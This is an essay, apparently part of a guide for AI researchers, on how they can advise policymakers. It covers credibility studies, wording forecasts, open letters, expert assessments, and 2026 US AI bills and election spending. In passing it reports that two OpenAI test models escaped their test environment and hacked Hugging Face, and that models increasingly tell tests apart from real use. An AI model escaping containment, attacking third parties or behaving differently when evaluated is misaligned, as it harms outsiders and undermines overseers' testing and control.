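Scientists can lose credibility by being open about their values, even if people distrust hidden motives. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed 494 Americans a slide from a talk by a fictional Dr. Spence about BPA, a chemical in plastics that may harm health. Some slides mentioned no values, while others said that Spence put economic growth or public health first. On a seven-point scale of qualities such as honesty and competence, Spence scored 0.75 points lower after professing the economic value and 0.31 lower after professing the health value.

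Spence lost more credibility when his conclusion matched his values. Among readers who put public health first, a Spence who shared that priority lost 0.63 points when he found BPA harmful, but almost nothing when he found it harmless. People seem to give a scientist credit for reaching a conclusion he would not have wanted. These subgroups were small, and the participants were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

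The Dutch professor who described his own garden seems to be an exception. He did not suffer for revealing his commitment, perhaps because most people approve of it and the topic has no obvious losers, whereas Spence declared a priority in a dispute between industry and health. A company researcher who reveals her employer is probably in a situation closer to Spence's. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest, and some of that distrust may extend to the companies' staff.

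### How far this carries over to AI

These experiments all concern fields other than AI. The closest large test on AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. According to Neuroscience News, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe for humanity, and others read about its present harms, such as discrimination, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines did not make people less concerned about present harms. This is evidence against the common objection that such warnings distract from those harms, but it leaves open whether people think less of the researcher who gives them.

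Smaller studies leave the same gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk on a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk after the talk was 70 percent, but people who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious played messages to focus groups. It reports that a case for AI guardrails worked with men and women of both ideologies when it began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and ended with catastrophes. A few focus groups can do little more than suggest a message worth testing properly.

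Legislators also differ from the participants in these experiments, who read one text by a stranger. A legislator's staff may meet the same researcher ten times and hear from her opponents in between. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, which can show what officials think but not how they react when a researcher recommends a bill.

AI researchers also can't appeal to a consensus as climate scientists can. Dr. Wilson's 400 parts per million was a measurement that other scientists would confirm. Warnings about AI are often forecasts, and experts disagree on which to give, so a reader who has heard one expert predict disaster can easily find another who doesn't. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk that worried them most, and the most popular choice, weapons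 and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent. A University College London team surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that existential risk is not their main concern (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

The finding about parties probably applies best to AI, because it depends on how people treat a political opponent and hardly at all on the science. The finding that most recommendations do little harm to credibility is less certain for AI, because it comes mostly from studies of scientists whom the public already trusted more than AI researchers, and whose audience was not wondering whether they had a financial stake.

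### Rules for wording advice

The most useful rule is to state the finding separately from the recommendation. Agley and colleagues point out that you can believe someone who says the water in a swimming pool is safe and still refuse to jump in, perhaps because you have a phone in your pocket. Similarly, a senator may accept that testing takes longer than nine days and still oppose a law about it. If a researcher puts the finding and the recommendation in one sentence, the senator has to reject the finding to reject the law.

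Presenting a recommendation as a choice also helps. *Advocacy* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025) cites research in which the public trusted climate scientists more when they offered policies as options rather than orders, much as Pielke's honest broker does. A researcher can do this and still state a preference, for instance by describing two testing rules and saying which she favors and why. She should also say whether she speaks as a scientist, as a citizen or for an organization, and stick to the parts of the question she has studied.

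Since party cues do the most damage, a letter about a policy should leave out parties and candidates. If journalists have named a bill after a politician, the letter can use its official title. Researchers who still decide that an election matters enough to endorse someone are entitled to, but they should do it under their own names and keep their laboratory or journal out of it. In Zhang's experiment, an institution's endorsement reduced trust both in the institution and in scientists who had nothing to do with the decision.

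Writers should disclose their interests in the letter, even though this may lose them some credibility. Readers need that information to judge the advice, and a reporter who later finds undisclosed shares will do more harm than disclosing them would have. Elliott and colleagues' results also suggest that writers can reduce the loss of credibility by mentioning any true conclusion that goes against their interests.

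Finally, a researcher should say what evidence would change her mind. None of these experiments tested this directly, but it lets a skeptical reader check whether her conclusion depends on evidence at all, and it gives both sides evidence to look for.

Audiences will still differ in how credible they find scientists. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, sorted 927 Americans into five groups on this basis, from "Enthusiasts" to the "Estranged". All five rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. Most readers are therefore more likely to doubt a researcher's motives than her competence, so saying who pays her and whom the policy would help should address their doubts better than saying more about her qualifications.

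### Rewriting one sentence

Researchers should also say how sure they are, and climate science has a well-developed vocabulary for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, ties its terms to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
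| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability, on a scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. This helps readers distinguish between estimates that have the same probability but different support. You can be very confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but you might also give a new technology a 50 percent chance of succeeding because you know almost nothing about it.

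Suppose the tester's first draft reads, "Companies refuse to test their dangerous models properly, and Congress must make them test for sixty days before it is too late."

She should first cut what she doesn't know. She has worked at one company, so she can't speak for "companies", and "refuse" is a guess about motives. She can replace the first half of the sentence with an account of her own nine-day test and its late discovery, if her employer lets her disclose it.

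"Before it is too late" implies a forecast, and she should state it in a form that someone could check. She might mean that at least one of the next twelve frontier models will be released to the public with a dangerous ability that its testers missed. Suppose she guesses that the chance of this is 10 percent for each model, and that the models are independent. The chance that testers miss nothing in all twelve is then 0.9^12, or about 28 percent, so the chance of at least one miss is about 72 percent, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale.

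The answer depends heavily on her guess. If she guesses 5 percent per model, the chance of a miss is 46 percent, or "about as likely as not", and if she guesses 20 percent, it is 93 percent, or "very likely". She has tested only two models and can't rule out either guess, so she should report low confidence. She should also give a number with the term, because "likely" covers everything from 66 percent up and readers will interpret it differently.

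Her evidence suggests that nine days is too short, but it gives no reason to recommend sixty days over thirty. She also has to admit that she is accepting delay in exchange for safety, and that other people may weigh the two differently.

Last, she needs a test that could prove her wrong. She might offer to drop the proposal if longer tests of ten released models turned up nothing that the original testers had missed. But if her 10 percent guess is right, ten clean results in a row would still happen 35 percent of the time, so they would be weak evidence against her. Thirty clean results would happen only 4 percent of the time, which makes thirty a much fairer test. The new version reads:

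> My team had nine days to test our company's latest model, and we found a dangerous ability on the eighth. If testing periods stay this short, I think there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of the next twelve frontier models will be released with a dangerous ability that its testers missed. I have low confidence in that number because I have tested only two models, both at one company. I would accept later releases to reduce this risk, so I favor a legal minimum testing period of more than nine days, though others may weigh the delay differently. I work for the company and own shares in it. I would drop the proposal if longer tests of thirty released models found nothing that the original testers had missed.

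At six sentences, this statement is too long for a campaign slogan, and a journalist may quote only one sentence of it. The researcher can prepare for that by making each sentence accurate by itself, which is why the forecast includes its probability instead of leaving it for a note at the end. The loss of force may matter less than it seems. The Dutch readers who got the advocate's text felt no more called to act than the others, and Dablander and colleagues found little evidence that a scientist's support for a protest changed people's views of drilling. Both experiments measured the effect of a single text on the public, so a blunter sentence might still be more effective in a long campaign or a private meeting with a senator.

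## Signing open letters and writing expert assessments

A senator can easily dismiss the tester's letter as one person's opinion because it has only one signature. Researchers who want more weight can join others in signing an open letter, which takes a few minutes, or in writing an expert assessment, which takes months.

### What signatures can show

An open letter can show that a view is more common than people thought. Many researchers may share a worry while each assumes that colleagues would find it silly. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. An employee can then raise the worry at work without first having to prove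 that it is respectable. A letter can also bring a request to journalists and officials who had never considered it.

Signatures cannot show what share of a field agrees. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 signatories. If 10,000 people at the signatories' companies could have signed, that would be 12 percent, and the others may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. A survey of a random sample would measure agreement much better. A long list is also weak evidence that the signatories are right, because people who have read the same results do not form their views independently.

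### Letters from 1945 to 2025

Scientists who built the atomic bomb tried to influence its use with both a report and a petition. In June 1945, seven of them at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the US government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would set off an arms race. That same month, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck report, and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the US had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August 1. Truman apparently had not seen it when the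 US bombed Hiroshima five days later.

Because the project was secret, the signatories could not go to the newspapers or Congress. Their petition also gave an incomplete picture of opinion in the laboratory. In a poll of 150 of its scientists that July, 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26 percent wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective. The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak openly. They organized, lobbied Congress and helped win the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put civilians in charge of atomic energy.

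Biologists had a much easier task in the 1970s because they were asking each other to stop. In July 1974 eleven of them, led by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It later relaxed them as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. The organizers had kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and most ethical questions. It also helped that, unlike in AI, few laboratories could do the work and one public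 agency paid for much of it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced such a pause, and Musk launched a rival AI company four months later.

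That May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no request for anyone in particular, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. About a week later, the British government announced the summit at Bletchley, where governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The statement may have helped bring about the summit, but the prime minister had met the heads of the same three companies a few days before it came out, so he was already interested.

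In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The United States has not adopted such a prohibition. The requirement for scientific consensus would also be hard to apply, because AI researchers have no accepted procedure for establishing that they have reached one.

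### Pacing the Frontier and the responses to it

*Pacing the Frontier* called for a US-backed international effort to make a slowdown possible if the world needs one, but not for a stop, as Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Its signatories were unusually senior and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the project, according to a July 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9.

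OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story. The headline misstates the employees' request, which was for the option to slow down.

The companies went further in the autumn. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they shared his concerns. Anthropic then released figures about its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and where the compute goes. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

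The Trump administration refused to slow AI development. Its officials were mostly answering Amodei's essay and the companies' warnings that followed, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of their views on the July letter. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the president saying "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said hasty regulation would mean losing the race to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

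Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, gave them the same advice a week later, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. He also wanted to talk with China about avoiding shared risks, and Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response if AI systems get out of control. The talks could become part of the international effort the signatories want, but an emergency force deals with accidents after they happen. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident, but she wrote this before the Democrats won Congress.

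By early December, the signatories had public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as some early work on measurement, but not the government backing they had asked for.

### Objections to open letters

The request in *Pacing the Frontier* is vague. "Technical and governance tools" could mean inspections of data centers, a treaty or a shared test, and a government that paid for one workshop could claim to have complied. Organizers accept this because each added detail drives away some signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI and Laura Weidinger of Google both signed, but they would probably not have signed the same ten-point plan. Gao signed because he thinks the world must slow a "deadly race", while Weidinger wrote more cautiously that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, people should be deliberate about introducing it.

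Vagueness in an open letter matters less if somebody follows up with details, which people can debate more usefully than the letter's wording. One signatory of the July letter, OpenAI's chief scientist, followed up in November with Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included data on how well the company's models predict text. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they can monitor AI systems better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected the same day that the raw scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's. Another signatory, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit, and released his company's data in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities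 for pacing the frontier*.

Critics also ask why people who fear the technology keep building it. The signatories answer that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A fishing crew can consistently support a catch limit and still go out every morning until there is one, because staying in port would leave the fish to other boats. That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't excuse the signatories from steps they could take alone. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A company could also publish internal data on its own, though Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

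The concern about self-interest is harder to dismiss. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators suggest that the two companies are seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sacks added that the companies could face enormous liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A request can be sensible whatever its motives, so it is more useful to ask who would control the result. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. If companies keep the right to make such redactions under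 an international agreement, other countries will have to trust much of the evidence without seeing it.

It is hard to show that a letter changed anything. The week before *Pacing the Frontier* came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei signed the letter, but in his September essay he wrote that the hack had convinced him the industry needed to slow down. Without the letter, the companies might have said and done much the same. But a letter may help allies find each other, as the atomic scientists did before their 1946 campaign, and that kind of influence leaves few traces. Signing takes so little time that even a small chance of influence can justify it, if the text is accurate and the signatory's job is safe. Organizing a letter takes far longer, so it needs a better reason.

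### How expert assessments work

Unlike an open letter, which states what its signatories want, an expert assessment is supposed to show what the evidence supports, and its authority depends on how its authors work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) treats the IPCC as the model for such assessments.

Governments and organizations nominate experts for each IPCC report. A bureau of scientists then selects the authors for their expertise, while balancing regions, institutions, disciplines and genders. Authors declare their conflicts of interest at the start. They work in three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

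IPCC authors assess the published research and circulate drafts for several rounds of comment by outside experts and governments. The 2021 physical-science volume received more than 78,000 comments. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Where they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations and use the IPCC's standard terms to say how sure they are.

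Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The procedure is slow, but a minister can't easily dismiss a summary that her own delegation approved.

Seeking agreement can lead experts to leave out the worst possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimeters of sea-level rise by the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the published research gave no agreed way to estimate it. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that year that such omissions could hide the outcomes policymakers most needed to hear about. Bommasani accepts the criticism and notes that AI experts, too, disagree most about extreme risks.

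The International AI Safety Report has a simpler procedure. Experts nominated by governments advise Yoshua Bengio's team of writers but do not approve the text line by line. The writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed, judging it by its originality, its impact and how openly its authors discuss methods, limitations and opposing views. Using such work matters in a field where a two-year-old result can be useless, but it leaves more to the writers' judgment. They record dissent by describing where experts disagree. The second edition, published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

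The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the IPCC in its ties to governments. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposes members from those who apply through an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. It appointed the first members in February 2026 over American objections. The founding resolution gives much less detail than the IPCC's rules do about how to weigh evidence or record dissent. The panel's main product is an annual summary that, like the IPCC's reports, should inform policy without prescribing it. The first was due for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

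### Should a conference form a consensus?

Bommasani thinks these bodies leave a gap. He distinguishes evidence synthesis, which means collecting and organizing what studies have found, from forming a scientific consensus, which means general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence. For example, researchers disagree about whether a law should cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Some think compute is a workable measure of risk, some think it is a poor one, and others would combine it with other measures. A synthesis would set out all three positions. To form a consensus, somebody would have to bring the researchers together to work out what they can all accept, such as which combined measures are worth trying.

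Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to do this. It drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and over 25,000 paper submissions in 2025, so few other gatherings could represent the field as well. He would leave the International AI Safety Report to its present job, which already takes over a hundred people many months. He considers the governments' AI summits too political. At the first, in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI risks. At the 2025 summit, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead.

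He suggests three cheap trials: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to build agreement, and debates at the conference, with surveys before and after the conference. The surveys would add the most to open letters, because the survey organizers would know how many people they had asked.

Many researchers would object that policy is not the job of a scientific conference, and Bommasani cites Boaz Barak's essay as an example of that attitude. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers, and that he has chosen questions that depend on technical knowledge, such as which tests of a model are valid. He would not ask the conference whether governments should regulate AI at all. This choice of questions fits Pielke's role of science arbiter.

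The other main objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better measurements or ways to reduce their uncertainty. The second point is stronger, because climate scientists had decades of temperature records to argue over, while AI researchers have no comparable record of advanced AI.

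Bommasani's answer on industry influence is less convincing. NeurIPS depends on AI companies for money, and many of its attendees and leaders work for them. He thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But organizers can replace a reviewer who has a conflict over one paper, while a ruling on how companies must test their models would affect the employers of a large part of the field at once. NeurIPS would at least have to publish results separately for company staff and academics, because the two groups gave very different answers in the interviews by Field and colleagues.

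NeurIPS does not appear to have adopted any of the three trials so far.

### A checklist before signing

1. Restate the request in your own words, including who should do what. If you can't, sign only if you think it is useful merely to show that the view is common.
2. Imagine the least careful headline that a journalist could write about the letter. If you would have to disown it, ask for clearer wording or add a comment of your own, as 76 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did.
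3. Check every factual claim and forecast. Your name will stand behind all of them, including those outside your field.
4. Find out who wrote the text, who paid for the campaign and who will meet officials afterwards. A letter without a plan for the following month is likely to end as a news story.
5. Ask what your name adds. If you have first-hand evidence that few others have, a signed account of it may be worth more than one more name on a list.
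6. Look for a part of the request that you or your employer could carry out now. Berg and his colleagues put off their own experiments before they asked others to.
7. Read your contract, and disclose any shares or funding that the proposal could affect.
8. Decide what you will do if a reporter or a senator's office calls the next day. If you would not want to defend the request in that conversation, don't sign it.

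## Taking part in legislation, lobbying and elections

A senator who likes the request in an open letter still has to turn it into a bill, get it through committee and find enough votes. Researchers can help at each stage, but the help legislators need changes.

### Where researchers can enter

A clear research result can affect which problems legislators decide to write bills about. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks had motivated her.

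Technical knowledge is most useful in drafting legislation. Congressional staff cover many subjects and have to define terms such as "frontier model" in words that a court can apply. A researcher can tell them which AI abilities can be measured, how a company might avoid a definition, and which harmless projects the definition would unintentionally cover. A one-page memo with proposed wording is more useful to them than a forty-page report.

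At a hearing, invited witnesses usually speak for about five minutes and then answer questions. Their written testimony becomes part of the public record, so careful evidence belongs there. Members of both parties may try to get a witness to endorse conclusions that her evidence doesn't support, and she should feel free to say she doesn't know.

Committees then amend the bill, often quickly. A researcher who dislikes a clause should send replacement wording that staff can insert into the bill, rather than a general objection. By the final vote, members mostly want to know what their party leaders, constituents and allies think. A researcher who calls them at that stage is acting as an issue advocate or a voter.

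After a law passes, a federal agency usually writes the detailed rules. It publishes a proposal and takes comments from anyone. If it doesn't respond to the significant ones, a court may strike the rule down. Campaigners have often lost interest by this stage, but it suits science arbiters. A comment with test data on how long an evaluation takes could change a deadline for every company the rule covers.

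### Legal and employer limits

American citizens and residents can write to their representatives without registering as lobbyists. Under federal law, a paid employee generally counts as a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact for her employer and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time she works for that employer over three months. Testimony to a committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information don't count as contacts. States have their own lobbying rules.

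American universities and most research nonprofits are charities under tax law, so they may do a limited amount of lobbying but may not support or oppose candidates. Their staff can campaign for or against candidates in their own time, without using the institution's name or money. Researchers can't charge lobbying to a federal grant, and government employees face tighter restrictions.

For company staff, the employment contract often matters more than lobbying law. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in early 2026, he said confidentiality agreements limited what he could say, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. A researcher who calls a legislator at her manager's request is lobbying for the company.

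### SB 1047 in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, along with expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol.

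Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026, required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and protected whistleblowers. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

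Leading researchers took opposite sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill and considered its demands a bare minimum given the dangers. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford feared that developers would stop sharing open-weight models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them, which would hurt universities and small companies. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning team, objected that the bill regulated a general technology instead of harmful uses.

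Both sides also had financial interests. Li ran a startup whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, and had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. After critics pointed out that the bill could bring the company business, he said he would give up his stake.

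The most detailed lobbying came at the amendment stage. In July Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a planned new regulator and to limit the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Legislators made both changes in part, and Anthropic's chief executive then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic was bargaining over its own regulation, but the episode shows that a specific request can achieve much more than general support or opposition.

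The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

The August amendments had kept the threshold Newsom objected to, and his criticism of it has some merit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. But a rule based on use would have missed the danger that worried the bill's supporters, that a very capable model might do harm in ways its developer never intended. Newsom had also heard from companies and national Democrats who opposed the bill, and nobody outside his office can say how much that mattered. He then asked Li and others for advice, which led to the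 California Report and, in 2025, to a narrower disclosure law, SB 53.

### The federal bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It applied mainly to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also had provisions on audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would give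 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

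Safety groups attacked this part at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had already started advertising in Trahan's home state. Roll Call also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it did not justify preempting the states.

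There is a reasonable case for preemption. A company that faces fifty different testing rules may spend more on lawyers without making its models safer, and a federal agency can hire specialists that a small state can't. Opponents object that preemption would stop states from responding to new dangers for three years, a very long time in AI, and that Congress moves slowly. Development is also hard to separate from use. Suppose a state requires companies to test chatbots for self-harm advice before offering them to children. The law is about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to pass. Researchers can help by explaining which safeguards a company can add after training.

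The sponsors had released the draft to collect this kind of comment. On July 23, seven weeks later, the same three Republicans and three Democrats introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from that week, calls this fast for Congress on any subject. A researcher who planned to write comments in August would have missed the first round.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new bill, would provide for "Federal oversight of the development and deployment" of frontier AI. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), says large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The responsible under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending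 thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, so researchers would have another chance to comment when the agency wrote its rules.

Licensed organizations would also continually assess the largest developers, according to the summary on BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not add their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, but they would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors.

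In a statement on Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, thanked researchers, experts and civil society groups for improving the draft. The statement shows that the sponsors wanted to be seen as listening to researchers, but not how much any researcher changed, since sponsors often praise their own process. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

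In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate bill. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters story that cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

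On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, hosted by ARI (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits of AI models, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The Senate draft seemed to partly meet the first request and to contradict the third. The individuals included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Alexander Turner, listed only as an AI researcher.

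A researcher who knows about audits but not about the division of power between Congress and the states could write separately about audits, as the safety tester did about testing periods. The coalition's advantage is its breadth. It includes Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several groups that work mainly on AI catastrophe, and most senators would find at least one of them hard to ignore.

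The November elections changed who will run these negotiations. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, and Cruz will lose his chairmanship. Bills that haven't passed expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again.

The Democrats still can't pass a strong law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Hashim estimates that the Democrats will be at least four short. Overriding a veto would take even more Republican votes, in both chambers. Republican sponsors wanted preemption and Democrats want binding duties, so trading one for the other is still the most likely route to a federal law. Researchers who want to influence the definitions should have their memos ready in January.

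### What the election money bought

Some researchers went further and gave money to candidates. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Guardrails Alliance, a group with support from tech workers, had raised $11.7 million and opposed candidates of both parties. Some Democrats complained that it might help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

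Most of the largest sums went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Subtracting the $48 million from this total wouldn't give the industry's share, because the $48 million includes individual donations and covers a period that ended earlier.

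The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has money from Anthropic, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred an associated nonprofit from using Anthropic's gift for elections. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

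| Race | Spending by the AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
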